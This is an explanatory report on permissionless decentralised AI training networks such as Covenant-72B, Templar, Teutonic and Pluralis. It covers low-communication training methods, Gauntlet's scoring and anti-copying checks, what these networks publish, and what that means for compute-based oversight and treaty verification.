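# The public visibility of permissionless AI training networks

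## What is a permissionless training network, and why does its visibility matter?

A permissionless training network is a group of computers with many separate owners that together train one AI model over the internet, and that anyone with suitable hardware may join without approval or identification. One such network produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) reports that at least 70 participants, or "peers", contributed during the run, with no more than 20 counting towards any one update. Peers joined and left freely without prior approval, and an automated scoring system selected whose work entered the model. Joining did require a data-centre server, since the organiser, Covenant AI, expected each peer to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

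Covenant-72B is modest by current standards, but it matters here because strangers could join its training. In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) counted about 160 chips behind it, against tens to hundreds of thousands for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and judged its performance to be on par with LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues claimed that it was the largest model of its kind, but that is uncertain. In the same month, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) responded with a 107-billion-parameter model that it dated to July 2025, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* has since announced a 100-billion-parameter run. The first source is a press release and the second comes from an enthusiasts' site, so neither settles which model is the largest.

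### Why training has usually needed one site

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces. Training sets those numbers. The computer takes a batch of text, uses the model to predict each next fragment of a word (a token), measures the error, and calculates what small change to each parameter would have reduced it. This set of changes is the gradient. The computer applies it, then repeats the cycle with new batches many thousands of times. A training run is the whole process, from the starting numbers to the finished model.

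The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on a trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the same figure and puts the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, about a thousand times higher.

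No single chip could finish such a job in a useful time. Developers therefore copy the model onto many groups of chips, give each group a different share of the text, and average the gradients after every batch so that the copies stay identical. This method, called data parallelism, needs fast connections between the groups. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a batch takes 4 seconds to process and an exchange over the public internet takes 60, so the chips do useful work only 6.25% of the time. Exchanges take far longer for very large models. Epoch AI calculated that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need about eight days for each exchange over a typical home connection. Training it would take about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

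*Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), reports that links between distant sites are 10 to 100 times slower than links inside a cluster. So developers have put thousands of chips in one place and joined them with expensive, very fast cables.

### Training with little communication

Low-communication training removes most of the exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), at Google DeepMind. Each participant starts from the same copy of the model, θ, and trains it alone on its own share of the data for many steps. Participant i then subtracts its trained version, θᵢ, from the shared model. The difference, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, is called its pseudo-gradient and represents the total change it proposes to the model. The participants average their pseudo-gradients, a second optimiser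 uses the average to update θ, and everyone starts again from the new version.

Averaging the copies stops working if they drift apart for too long. Douillard and colleagues tried intervals of 50 to 2,000 local steps between exchanges and settled on 500, which is why later accounts cite up to 500 steps. At that setting, eight participants communicated 500 times less than ordinary data parallelism requires. Their model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for a conventionally trained model that used the same amount of compute. With 1,000 steps between exchanges, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than with 50. In the worked example from Kryś and colleagues, 500 local steps take 2,000 seconds and each exchange takes 60 seconds, so the chips are busy 97% of the time.

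These experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters, 180 times smaller than Covenant-72B, and opinions differ on how well the method scales. Kryś and colleagues and Epoch AI both rely on a follow-up study by Charles and colleagues, but they emphasize different findings. Kryś and colleagues note that the method improves as models grow and sometimes beats conventional training. Epoch AI notes that it becomes less efficient as participants are added. Going from one participant to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 participants implies six times the FLOP for the same result. These findings can both be true, but the loss of efficiency is the bigger problem for a network that hopes to grow by admitting more strangers, and a run with 20 contributors at a time does not test it.

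Covenant-72B used a descendant of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo, which exchanges data more often but sends much less each time. Peers trained alone for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, and then compressed their pseudo-gradients. A peer kept only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, rounded each to two bits, and used another 12 bits to record its position. This reduced a block from 131,072 bits, at 32 bits per number, to 896, making it about 146 times smaller. The peer stored what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so that small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

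Exchanging and averaging the results took a mean of 70 seconds, over connections of no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, whose model was about a seventh of the size.

### Who contributes, and who may join

Very different kinds of operator use the same training techniques, and the terms for this training do not always distinguish between them. Dong and colleagues call training "decentralized" both when one company links its own data centres and when volunteers pool their machines. Kryś and colleagues separate the two cases by how many parties contribute computers and how many locations those computers are in.

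| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised (Grok 3) | Distributed (GPT-4.5) |
| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralised (hypothetical) | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1) |

In this usage, distributed training has a single coordinating owner. Companies use it mainly because the largest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and that much electricity is hard to obtain at one site. Decentralised training uses computers from many separate parties, with little or no central control. In their conference slides, Kryś and colleagues describe its supporters' motives as mainly ideological, citing open-source development and a wish to keep power from concentrating in a few firms.

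Kryś and colleagues found no training protocol that was fully decentralised in 2025. Some relied on one server to combine the updates, others on an organisation that assigned the work and monitored the machines. Covenant-72B's developers also kept some control. They chose the design and the data, extended the training schedule when fewer peers joined than planned, and reduced the size of each shared update when progress stalled late in the run.

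The grid does not show whether strangers may join a network. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are both in the bottom right-hand cell, but Prime Intellect admitted only contributors it had approved to INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues call such networks whitelisted, and they put Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter project of the start-up Nous Research, in the same class. In a permissionless network, no one approves the contributors, so the organiser must coordinate and pay people it does not know. Covenant AI did this through a blockchain, Bittensor. A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies on many computers, so anyone can read it and no single keeper can change it unnoticed. A token is a unit of value on such a ledger that holders can trade for ordinary money. According to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*, some participants earn Bittensor's token, TAO, for AI work and others earn it for judging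 the quality of that work.

### What oversight has relied on

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that regulating only the use of finished models would fail against the gravest risks. Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and thieves can steal weights that a developer meant to keep private. Some harms can also spread far beyond the computer running the model, as when a user shares a pathogen design that the model produced. Knowing about a powerful model while its developer is still training it gives officials time to prepare and lets states check whether others are keeping to an agreement.

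Computing hardware is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and deny to particular buyers, and a handful of firms dominate their design and manufacture. Data and algorithms are harder to track because people can easily copy them. Large training runs have also needed thousands of chips in one building, which uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023, few enough for a regulator to check individually.

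Proposals for international monitoring build on this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)

 lists satellite and infrared images, inspections of suspect sites and the records of data-centre suppliers as ways to find an undeclared cluster, and names decentralised training as a difficulty for all such searches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts numbers on the difficulty. If a forbidden run needs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in one place, inspectors can concentrate on the few sites that large. If the operator can spread the run over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, they have to watch many more buildings, and more intrusively.

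It is uncertain how soon this will matter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. Epoch AI found that decentralised projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but doubted that they could gather enough chips to catch up before 2030.

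These warnings concern the dispersal of hardware, which is only part of a monitor's problem. A regulator or treaty inspector may want to know whether a training run exists, how large it is, who runs it, and what it produces. A big data centre helps with the first three, because its power supply makes it detectable, its chips limit the FLOP it can deliver in a given time, and it has an owner. It offers little evidence of what the resulting model can do.

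Some of the four answers can be public while others are not. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, but the distances between them are not public. This makes it an undisclosed run, in which the developer is known but some of the details are not. In a hidden run, the operator conceals that any training is happening. Covenant-72B's existence was never in doubt and its weights are free to download, but Lidin and colleagues could give only a minimum for the number of contributors, because accounts on Bittensor can change hands.

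This contrast leads to the claim that monitors should focus on operators who copy open networks' methods in private, because they are harder to detect than the networks themselves. An open network's organizers have to tell strangers where to find it and what to do, so nobody needs satellites to discover it. The methods are also public, and the DiLoCo paper sets out the algorithm in fifteen lines. A company or a state could run the same procedure on its own machines, in buildings too small to attract notice, and publish nothing. The claim depends on how much open participation forces a network to disclose, how many of the monitor's four questions those disclosures answer, and whether the methods work as well for an operator with something to hide.

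## What do these networks publish about themselves?

Training networks publish recruitment announcements, code repositories, live dashboards, on-chain records, checkpoints and technical papers. The operators write nearly all of this material. An outsider can download a model and test it, or read a blockchain directly, but has to trust the operator on most other points, including the figures on a dashboard.

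### Before and during a run

A recruitment announcement is often the first public sign of a training run. In a 2024 post seeking computers for INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect gave the planned size of the model and named several contributing organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models.

Announcements describe plans, however, which can slip. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which introduced the company's Psyche network, set a target of 20 trillion tokens for Consilience. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested for their March 2026 paper had reached 1.2 trillion, or 6% of the target, and they described the run as ongoing.

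Nous Research publishes the code for Psyche, and the start-up Pluralis Research publishes the code for Agora, its own training system. The paper *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis's method in enough detail for others to copy it. For example, it reports that the machines collectively process 2,048 samples of text before each update and average 5% of the parameters every 20 updates. Code repositories explain the training procedure, but they do not show who is running the code or whether anyone is.

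Dashboards fill part of that gap during a run. Pluralis's dashboard draws on two monitoring systems. One collects readings from each machine, such as how busy its chip is and how much bandwidth it uses. The other combines readings from across the run, including the loss (the model's average prediction error) and the FLOP the machines have contributed. Nous Research publishes real-time statistics on training progress and active models.

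Avraham and colleagues separate the software that trains the model from "managed services" such as the monitors and the dashboard. They note that the training software is sufficient on its own, so an operator could switch off the dashboard and continue training.

Second-hand reports of dashboards also need care. Teutonic is a Bittensor project that replaced Covenant AI's in April 2026, and its dashboard records each contest between rival versions of a model. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reported that the loss had fallen from about 13 to the low 5s, and also that the best model had a perplexity of 5.75. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 5.75 means a loss of about 1.75. The article probably mislabeled one measure as the other.

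### What goes on the blockchain

An operator can change a dashboard at will, but not the records on a blockchain. How much a network records there depends on its design. In Psyche, a program on the Solana blockchain coordinates training. It stores information about the run and the list of participants, moves participants from one phase of training to the next, and receives the web address of new checkpoints.

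Covenant AI put less on the Bittensor blockchain. Its peers uploaded their compressed pseudo-gradients to Cloudflare's cloud storage and gave the rest of the network access. This kept large files off the blockchain, which recorded registered accounts. Lidin and colleagues used those records to arrive at their minimum of 70 participants.

Pluralis coordinated its run through a distributed hash table, a directory that the participating machines hold jointly. Each machine renews its entry about every 30 seconds, and the entry disappears soon after the machine leaves the run, so the directory keeps no lasting history. Pluralis reports that 330 contributor nodes took part. Checking that figure months later means relying on the company's own logs, whereas the accounts on Bittensor could still be recounted.

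### Checkpoints and papers

Weights are the easiest output to check without the operator's help. Covenant AI released intermediate and final checkpoints under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. In Psyche, some participants upload a checkpoint to Hugging Face after each stretch of training, which might last 500 steps.

These releases let competitors test one another's models. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, a progress report from partway through the Covenant-72B run, compares the model's first checkpoint with two other decentralised runs and with K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size. Lidin and colleagues later tested the public checkpoints of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve.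 Consilience had four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, so ranking the two by announced size would have put them in the wrong order.

Technical papers usually give the fullest account, but they tend to appear after training has ended. Avraham and colleagues disclosed that machines joined Pluralis's 40-day run 669 times and left it 607 times. Lidin and colleagues reported that an average of 24.4 peers submitted work at each step, and 16.9 of them counted towards the update. Outside commentary may simply repeat the developers' figures. Clark's chip count for Covenant-72B, for example, matches the developers' own figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

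### Who could actually join

Lists of decentralised training runs often include INTELLECT-1 and Consilience alongside Covenant-72B, even though Lidin and colleagues class the first two as whitelisted. Covenant AI had an interest in making that distinction, because open participation was its main claim to novelty. But Nous Research's own account supports the classification of Consilience, since the company planned to begin with a "permissioned testnet" and open the network later.

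Prime Intellect's recruitment post for INTELLECT-1 said that "anyone can now contribute resources", but Lidin and colleagues describe the run as permissioned, so an offer of hardware did not guarantee a place. They give its peak size as 14 nodes with a total of 112 H100 chips.

Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, involved far more machines. Epoch AI counted over 800 nodes and called it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Prime Intellect started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and the nodes generated attempts for it to learn from. Generating attempts is less demanding than training a model from scratch, because a machine can use a slightly outdated copy of the model and wait longer to exchange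 data.

Participant counts are a poor guide to the size of a run because what counts as one participant varies between networks. One of INTELLECT-2's nodes might only generate text, most of Pluralis's nodes were consumer graphics cards, and a Covenant-72B peer was a whole data-centre server.

Permissionless networks can also be expensive to join. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz used mid-2026 cloud rates to estimate that running a Covenant-72B peer costs about $50 an hour, or $36,000 for a 30-day month, and concluded that "almost no one can join". Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which was promoting a cheaper design.

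### Networks that split the model

Macrocosmos and Pluralis reduce the hardware each participant needs by splitting the model across machines. In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, every peer held a complete copy. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few of the model's layers, does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the next machine, so a participant can contribute a single graphics card. This creates much more traffic, because data has to cross the internet at every boundary between machines, and both companies have developed ways to compress it. Macrocosmos reduced each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2.

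Macrocosmos built its network, IOTA, on Bittensor and opened it to anyone in June 2025, with a target of 15 billion parameters. According to Cruz, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately. The company spent most of a year on small experiments before attempting Orion-100B, which some supporters have presented as the new upper limit for decentralised training.

Cruz himself describes the run more modestly, as a test of whether the system works, and lists permissionless participation as a later step. Macrocosmos provisioned all 48 chips itself, from several providers and in five American data centres. One party therefore controlled the whole run, which makes it distributed training in Kryś and colleagues' terms. The run lasted about two days before the company stopped it to save money, and it covered 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. Macrocosmos does have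 an open network, Train at Home, but it trains smaller models. Cruz described it as live in a report available by 2 June 2026.

Pluralis had the opposite mixture of openness and control. Its run produced Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Avraham and colleagues call participation in the run permissionless. A component called the Authorizer admitted each machine after verifying its software, assigned it to a part of the model and limited how quickly newcomers could enter. Contributors also needed a minimum connection speed. A stranger could meet these technical conditions, but Pluralis ran the Authorizer and could presumably have stopped admitting machines.

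Contributors who joined had limited roles. Pluralis divided the model into seven stages, ran the first and last itself, and let outsiders hold copies of the middle five. It averaged the contributors' copies only on its own machines, because it could not rely on a volunteer to stay connected throughout. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

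Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, and they want to keep a model's value within the network that trained it. That would make Pluralis's future models less open than Covenant-72B. But the claim that no party has the full weights is hard to reconcile with their description of the 2026 run. Pluralis ran the model's first and last stages, needed its own machines in each middle stage to do the averaging, and had its nodes save regular checkpoints to cloud storage. Together, its machines appear to have held the full weights.

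The table compares the projects. The admission rules and token counts for INTELLECT-1 and Consilience come from Covenant AI, a competitor, and most of the other entries are the projects' own claims.

| Project | Who could join | Ledger or other coordination | Progress information | Code and weights | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Approved contributors (INTELLECT-1) | Company platform | Named partners; reported node counts and speed | INTELLECT-1 weights open | INTELLECT-1: 10B parameters, 1T tokens (2024) |
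| Nous Research: Psyche | Approved contributors at first | Solana | Live statistics on progress and active models | Code and Consilience checkpoints open | Consilience: 40B, 1.2T of a planned 20T tokens (by March 2026) |
| Covenant AI: Templar | Anyone with a suitable server | Bittensor | Reports during the run, then a paper | Intermediate and final weights open | Covenant-72B: 72B, 1.1T tokens (March 2026) |
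| Teutonic | Anyone, with any hardware | Bittensor | Live record of contests and the best model's loss | Code and weights open; tokenizer missing | Teutonic-I: 8.6B, total training tokens unknown (August 2026) |
| Macrocosmos: IOTA | Orion-100B: the company's rented chips only; Train at Home: anyone | Bittensor | Report after the run | Model design and settings published | Orion-100B: 100B, 1.1B tokens (by June 2026) |
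| Pluralis: Agora | Anyone who met the technical conditions | Shared directory | Live training progress | Code open; design splits the weights between machines | Pluralis-8B: 8.6B, 500B tokens (by July 2026) |

Covenant-72B used the most training compute of any permissionless run in the table with a known token count. Orion-100B has more parameters, but it was trained on far too little text to become useful.

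### What was still running in late 2026

A list of live networks can be out of date within months. In December 2025, Epoch AI named Covenant AI's Templar as the largest active network it had found. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor after a dispute with the blockchain's co-founder, Jacob Steeves (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). The Covenant-72B weights remained available, but the network that trained the model lost its operator.

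Other projects had also finished runs or changed direction. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in a conventional, centralised setting, according to Epoch AI. Pluralis-8B was complete by July 2026. Nous Research's website still invited visitors to view live runs on 31 July, but this does not establish whether any training was under way at the time or whether Consilience was any closer to 20 trillion tokens.

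The clearest evidence of later activity comes from Templar's old subnet on Bittensor. Steeves, who uses the name Const online, relaunched it as Teutonic within days of Covenant AI's departure. TAO Daily quoted him promising a 30-billion-parameter model in a month and, eventually, one with a trillion parameters. By 17 June, TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* had reported that a larger model was in training. In August, Teutonic released Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters but is marketed as having 10 billion.

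In Teutonic, participants, whom Bittensor calls miners, compete to improve a model. They download the current best version, train it further and submit the result as a challenger, which replaces it if the challenger predicts text better by a sufficient margin. *Teutonic-I 10B*, dendriteholdings' model page on Hugging Face, reports that the contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026 and that challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels.

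The same page gives Teutonic-I an average score of 62.28% across 11 tests, ahead of Covenant-72B's 57.55%, but notes that nobody has independently reproduced the results. The organisers have not named the 12 datasets they used to judge the challengers, nor have they documented any check for test questions in the training data. Such a check matters here because Teutonic-I beat a model more than eight times its size. Outsiders would struggle to run their own tests because the release lacks the tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model reads.

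Teutonic is easier to join than Templar was, since miners can use any hardware and any training method, but observers can see less of the training. Templar's peers had to train on data that the organiser assigned, follow a common schedule, and share a pseudo-gradient after each round. A Teutonic miner can choose the data and do all the training in private, and must show the network only the finished challenger.

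## Why does open participation require publication?

The organisers of a permissionless network pay strangers for unsupervised work. How much the network has to publish depends largely on how the organisers check that work. Teutonic's validators need only the finished models, whereas Templar's validators needed individual updates to test, and its peers needed those updates to use.

Templar scored the updates with a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, co-wrote the paper.

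### One round of Gauntlet

Every peer starts the round with the same copy of the model, θ. A shared rule assigns each peer a portion of the training data based on its identity and the round number. Each peer p trains on its portion, and optionally on more data, then compresses the resulting pseudo-gradient, Δₚ.

Next, the peer uploads Δₚ to its own cloud storage folder during a short window at the end of the round. Submissions outside the window do not count. The peer has already posted the keys for reading the folder on the Bittensor blockchain, so anyone who reads the ledger, including validators and other peers, can download the file. With cloud storage, peers do not have to open their machines to direct connections, and the timestamps show who missed the window.

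A validator makes quick checks on many peers. It confirms that each file arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few numbers from the peer's copy of the model with its own, to catch peers whose copies are more than about three updates out of step. Finding out whether an update is any good takes more computing, so the validator does this for only a few peers, which it picks at random. It measures the model's loss on a sample of data, applies the peer's update, and measures the loss again:

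LossScore(Δₚ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔₚ, D)

Here D is the sample of data, L is the loss, and β sets how far the validator moves the model in the direction the peer proposes. If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.996, the LossScore is 0.004. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score. The validator keeps β smaller than the normal training step because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many.

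LossScores vary a lot between rounds, even for a peer that does nothing differently. Within a single round, though, peers that processed more data tended to score higher. The validator therefore ranks the peers it has tested and enters the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer contests. This gives each peer a running LossRating.

### Catching copied work

A peer that can read other peers' updates could download a good one and submit it as its own before the window closes. One operator could also register several times and submit the same update under each name. Either trick would earn a good LossScore for no extra work.

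Gauntlet's defence relies on the assigned data. A model usually improves most on the text it has just trained on, so an honest peer's update should reduce the loss more on its assigned data than on random data. A copied update comes from somebody else's portion and should show no such difference. The validator keeps a running average of the comparison, μₚ:

new μₚ = γ × old μₚ + (1 − γ) × sign[LossScore(Δₚ, assigned data) − LossScore(Δₚ, random data)]

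The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned data and −1 if it helped more on the random data. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much past results count. If γ were 0.9, ten positive results in a row would raise the average μₚ from 0 to 0.65. A copier's results would be positive about as often as negative, which would keep its average near 0. The validator also multiplies μₚ by 0.75 each time a peer fails the quick checks, so eight failures in a row would cut it to a tenth.

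The comparison is evidence that the assigned data influenced the update, but it does not measure how much computing the peer did. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour could escape detection, and that a peer could submit one damaging update before its score fell.

### From scores to payment

The validator multiplies the two running measures to get a peer's overall score:

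PeerScoreₚ = μₚ × LossRatingₚ

A copier with μₚ near 0 therefore scores close to 0, however useful its stolen updates are. To turn scores into shares of the reward, the validator subtracts the lowest score, m, from every score, raises the results to a power, c, and divides each by the total:

shareₚ = (PeerScoreₚ − m)ᶜ ÷ Σₖ (PeerScoreₖ − m)ᶜ

The symbol Σₖ means a sum over all the peers. In the test run, c was 2. Suppose three peers have scores of 1, 2 and 4. Subtracting the lowest score leaves 0, 1 and 3, and squaring gives 0, 1 and 9. These add up to 10, so the peers receive 0, 0.1 and 0.9 of the reward. The best peer earns nine times as much as the second, though its score is only twice as high.

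Squaring also discourages operators from splitting their hardware among many accounts. A peer 3 points above the lowest score contributes 9 to the total. If its operator split it into three peers, each 1 point above the lowest, together they would contribute only 3. Real scores would not divide so neatly, but the formula favours one strong peer over several weak ones.

The scores also determine which updates enter the model. The highest-scoring peers have equal influence, and the rest have none. If the network in the example accepted two updates per round, the second and third peers would influence the model equally despite the large gap in their pay.

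Gauntlet posts the reward shares on the blockchain. Several validators can score the same peers, and each must put up a stake of tokens, which it risks losing if it behaves dishonestly or makes errors. A procedure called Yuma Consensus combines their scores to determine how many tokens each peer receives. In Gauntlet's first version, however, only the validator with the largest stake provided the list of top peers and the location of the checkpoints that newcomers downloaded.

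### From 1.2 billion parameters to 72 billion

Templar first used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The run lasted 20,000 rounds, each of which combined updates from the 15 highest-scoring peers. Validators could evaluate five peers per round. Anyone could register, and the organisers supplied a basic training program that participants could modify.

On three standard tests, the finished model scored within half a percentage point of one the team trained conventionally for the same number of steps. But the two may have used different amounts of data. The conventional model processed 120 billion tokens, while Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that Templar's peers processed between 100 billion and 200 billion. The basic program used about 400,000 tokens per peer per round, and peers had a financial reason to process more. Gauntlet's validators had to check whether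 an update was useful, but they could pay for it without measuring how much work went into it.

Peers needed a common version of the model. In an earlier version of the system, their copies could diverge, and when an update scored badly, the team struggled to tell whether the update was poor or the peer had started from a different model. In a simulation of the later version, the ratings quickly revealed a peer that was three rounds behind.

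Covenant-72B kept the scoring method but needed a different way to exchange updates. Peers in the smaller run used a method called DeMo, which sent a compressed update after each gradient calculation. Covenant AI replaced it with SparseLoCo, which exchanges updates less often and carries unsent changes forward. If e stands for a peer's store of unsent changes, its calculations were:

sent update = compress(0.95e + Δₚ)

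new e = 0.95e + Δₚ − sent update

Suppose one parameter should change by 0.3 in every round, but this is too small to rank among the 64 largest changes in its block. The peer carries most of the unsent change forward, so the total grows to 0.585 in the second round and about 0.856 in the third, until it is large enough to send. The published file therefore contains only the largest accumulated changes, about 1.6% of the entries in each block, and the rest stay on the peer's machine.

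Covenant AI also made smaller changes to the scoring and averaging. Assigned portions of data could overlap, and a peer received a negative score if its update helped more on random data than on its own portion. Before averaging the updates, the system scaled them relative to their median size so that no peer could dominate the result by submitting very large numbers. The organisers converted all the training text into tokens in advance and put it in cloud storage, so that peers didn't have to convert it and validators tested each peer on the right portion.

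### What strangers need to see

Gauntlet's requirements come from letting strangers in, judging their work, and paying them. The table shows what each requires and how an organiser might disclose less.

| Disclosure | Why participants need it | How an organiser could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The run's existence and entry terms | To find the run and decide whether to join | Advertise in fewer places, though strangers must still be able to find it |
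| Software or a technical specification | To produce compatible updates | Distribute a finished program without its source code |
| Current weights | To start from the same model as everyone else | Give each participant only part of the model |
| Training data | To train on an assigned portion and check that others did | Let participants supply their own data |
| Other peers' updates | To calculate the next version of the model | Have a central server combine the updates |
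| Scores and payments | To check that the rewards follow the rules | Pay privately and ask participants to trust the organiser |

The first row is the hardest to avoid, because strangers cannot join a run they have never heard of. The others depend on the design, but whatever a permissionless network gives to every participant is effectively public, because an observer can join without being vetted or bound to secrecy. Joining Covenant-72B was expensive, but observers could see the updates without joining because the storage keys were on the blockchain.

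Even with a central server, participants who received the full model after every round could subtract the old version from the new one and recover the combined change. The server would hide only each peer's contribution to that change.

The same reasoning applies to the finished weights. Every Covenant-72B peer held a complete copy of the model, so Covenant AI could not have kept the result of the open run secret from them. The Apache licence added legal permission to use weights that the peers already had. Covenant AI could, however, have kept the chat version private. Lidin and colleagues report that they produced it offline after the open run, by training the model on a further 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and other examples.

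Dashboards, technical papers and test results are also optional. A validator can score an update without a public graph of the loss, and the blockchain can pay peers whether or not anyone writes a paper. Organisers still have good reasons to publish, because a stranger considering renting an expensive server will want evidence that the run is making progress, and token holders will want evidence that their tokens are worth something. Those pressures could weaken once a network had enough contributors.

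Payment is also optional. Volunteers can pool their computers without a token or a public ledger, as they did for Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) argues that volunteers alone could never match the computing power of frontier developers. Folding@home peaked in 2020 at 1.2 exaFLOPS, or 1.2 billion billion operations per second, from more than 2 million devices. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 could theoretically perform about 350 exaFLOPS.

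Long, who works at Pluralis, contrasts this with Bitcoin, whose miners earn tokens. The miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what Meta's chips would draw. This is evidence that payment can attract a huge amount of hardware, but not that the hardware would be suitable for AI training, which needs a different type of arithmetic from Bitcoin mining. Still, if Long is right that large networks must pay their contributors, they will also need some way to convince strangers that the payments are fair.

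### Admitting strangers while publishing less

How much a permissionless network discloses depends partly on its design, which can change. Several techniques could let a network admit strangers while disclosing less than Templar did. The network would still have to recruit people, so the existence of the run would stay public, but some of these techniques could hide much of the rest.

**Delayed scores.** Bittensor can already keep validators' scores secret for a time. Its documentation page *Commit Reveal* calls these scores "weights", but they are not a model's weights. It explains that the scores must be public for participants to see that rewards are fair, but that a lazy validator can then copy the latest consensus instead of testing the miners. If the subnet's owner turns on the delay, the blockchain stores each validator's scores encrypted, and even the validator that submitted them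 cannot decrypt them until a separate network called Drand releases the key at a set time.

The owner chooses how long the scores stay hidden, measured in "tempos" of typically 361 blocks each. With a setting of three, scores submitted in tempo 10 become readable at the start of tempo 13. A validator that copies old scores should then submit different scores from the others, unless the miners' performance has barely changed.

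This technique only delays the publication of scores that affect pay, because a score does not count towards anyone's pay until the blockchain has decrypted it. The delay is available across Bittensor but is off by default, although Bittensor's *commit-weights* describes a command that lets a validator encrypt its scores regardless of the subnet's setting. Neither paper on Gauntlet mentions the feature, so it is unclear whether Covenant-72B's validators used it.

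Some chips, known as trusted hardware, have a sealed area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. They can also issue signed statements about which program they are running. If every contributor had such a chip, a network could send them encrypted weights and data, and use the signed statements in place of some checks on their updates. Strangers could then help train a model without seeing it.

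A system that relied on secure chips would require trust in the chip's manufacturer and exclude anyone without a suitable chip. Participants would also want to know what the approved program did before running it on their machines, which is a reason to publish the code. Covenant-72B is not evidence that such a system would work at scale, because its validation system, Gauntlet, makes no assumptions about a peer's hardware and evaluates only what the peer submits. Pluralis verifies contributors' software when they join, but software verification alone does not stop the owner of a machine from reading its memory.

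In principle, a peer could attach a cryptographic proof that it had done the right calculation, and a validator could check the proof without repeating the work. With a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true, the validator would not need to see the peer's data either. The peer would still have to send the update itself to whoever was combining the results.

Long argued that a useful proof would have to take little computation to produce and check compared with calculating the gradient, and be much smaller than the gradient so as not to slow the network down. He concluded in December 2024 that no effective method existed for frontier training. One obstacle is that computers round numbers and can add them in different orders, so two machines can get slightly different results from the same layer and data even when both do the calculation correctly. The field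 may have progressed since then, but neither Gauntlet nor Covenant-72B relied on such proofs.

There are simpler ways to check the calculation. Long suggests that contributors put up a deposit, which they lose if a spot check finds a false result. Macrocosmos chose to repeat some of the work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes how a validator picks a miner at random, repeats part of its training and compares the results. Miners do not know when a validator is monitoring them, and they earn a fixed amount for each piece of work they complete.

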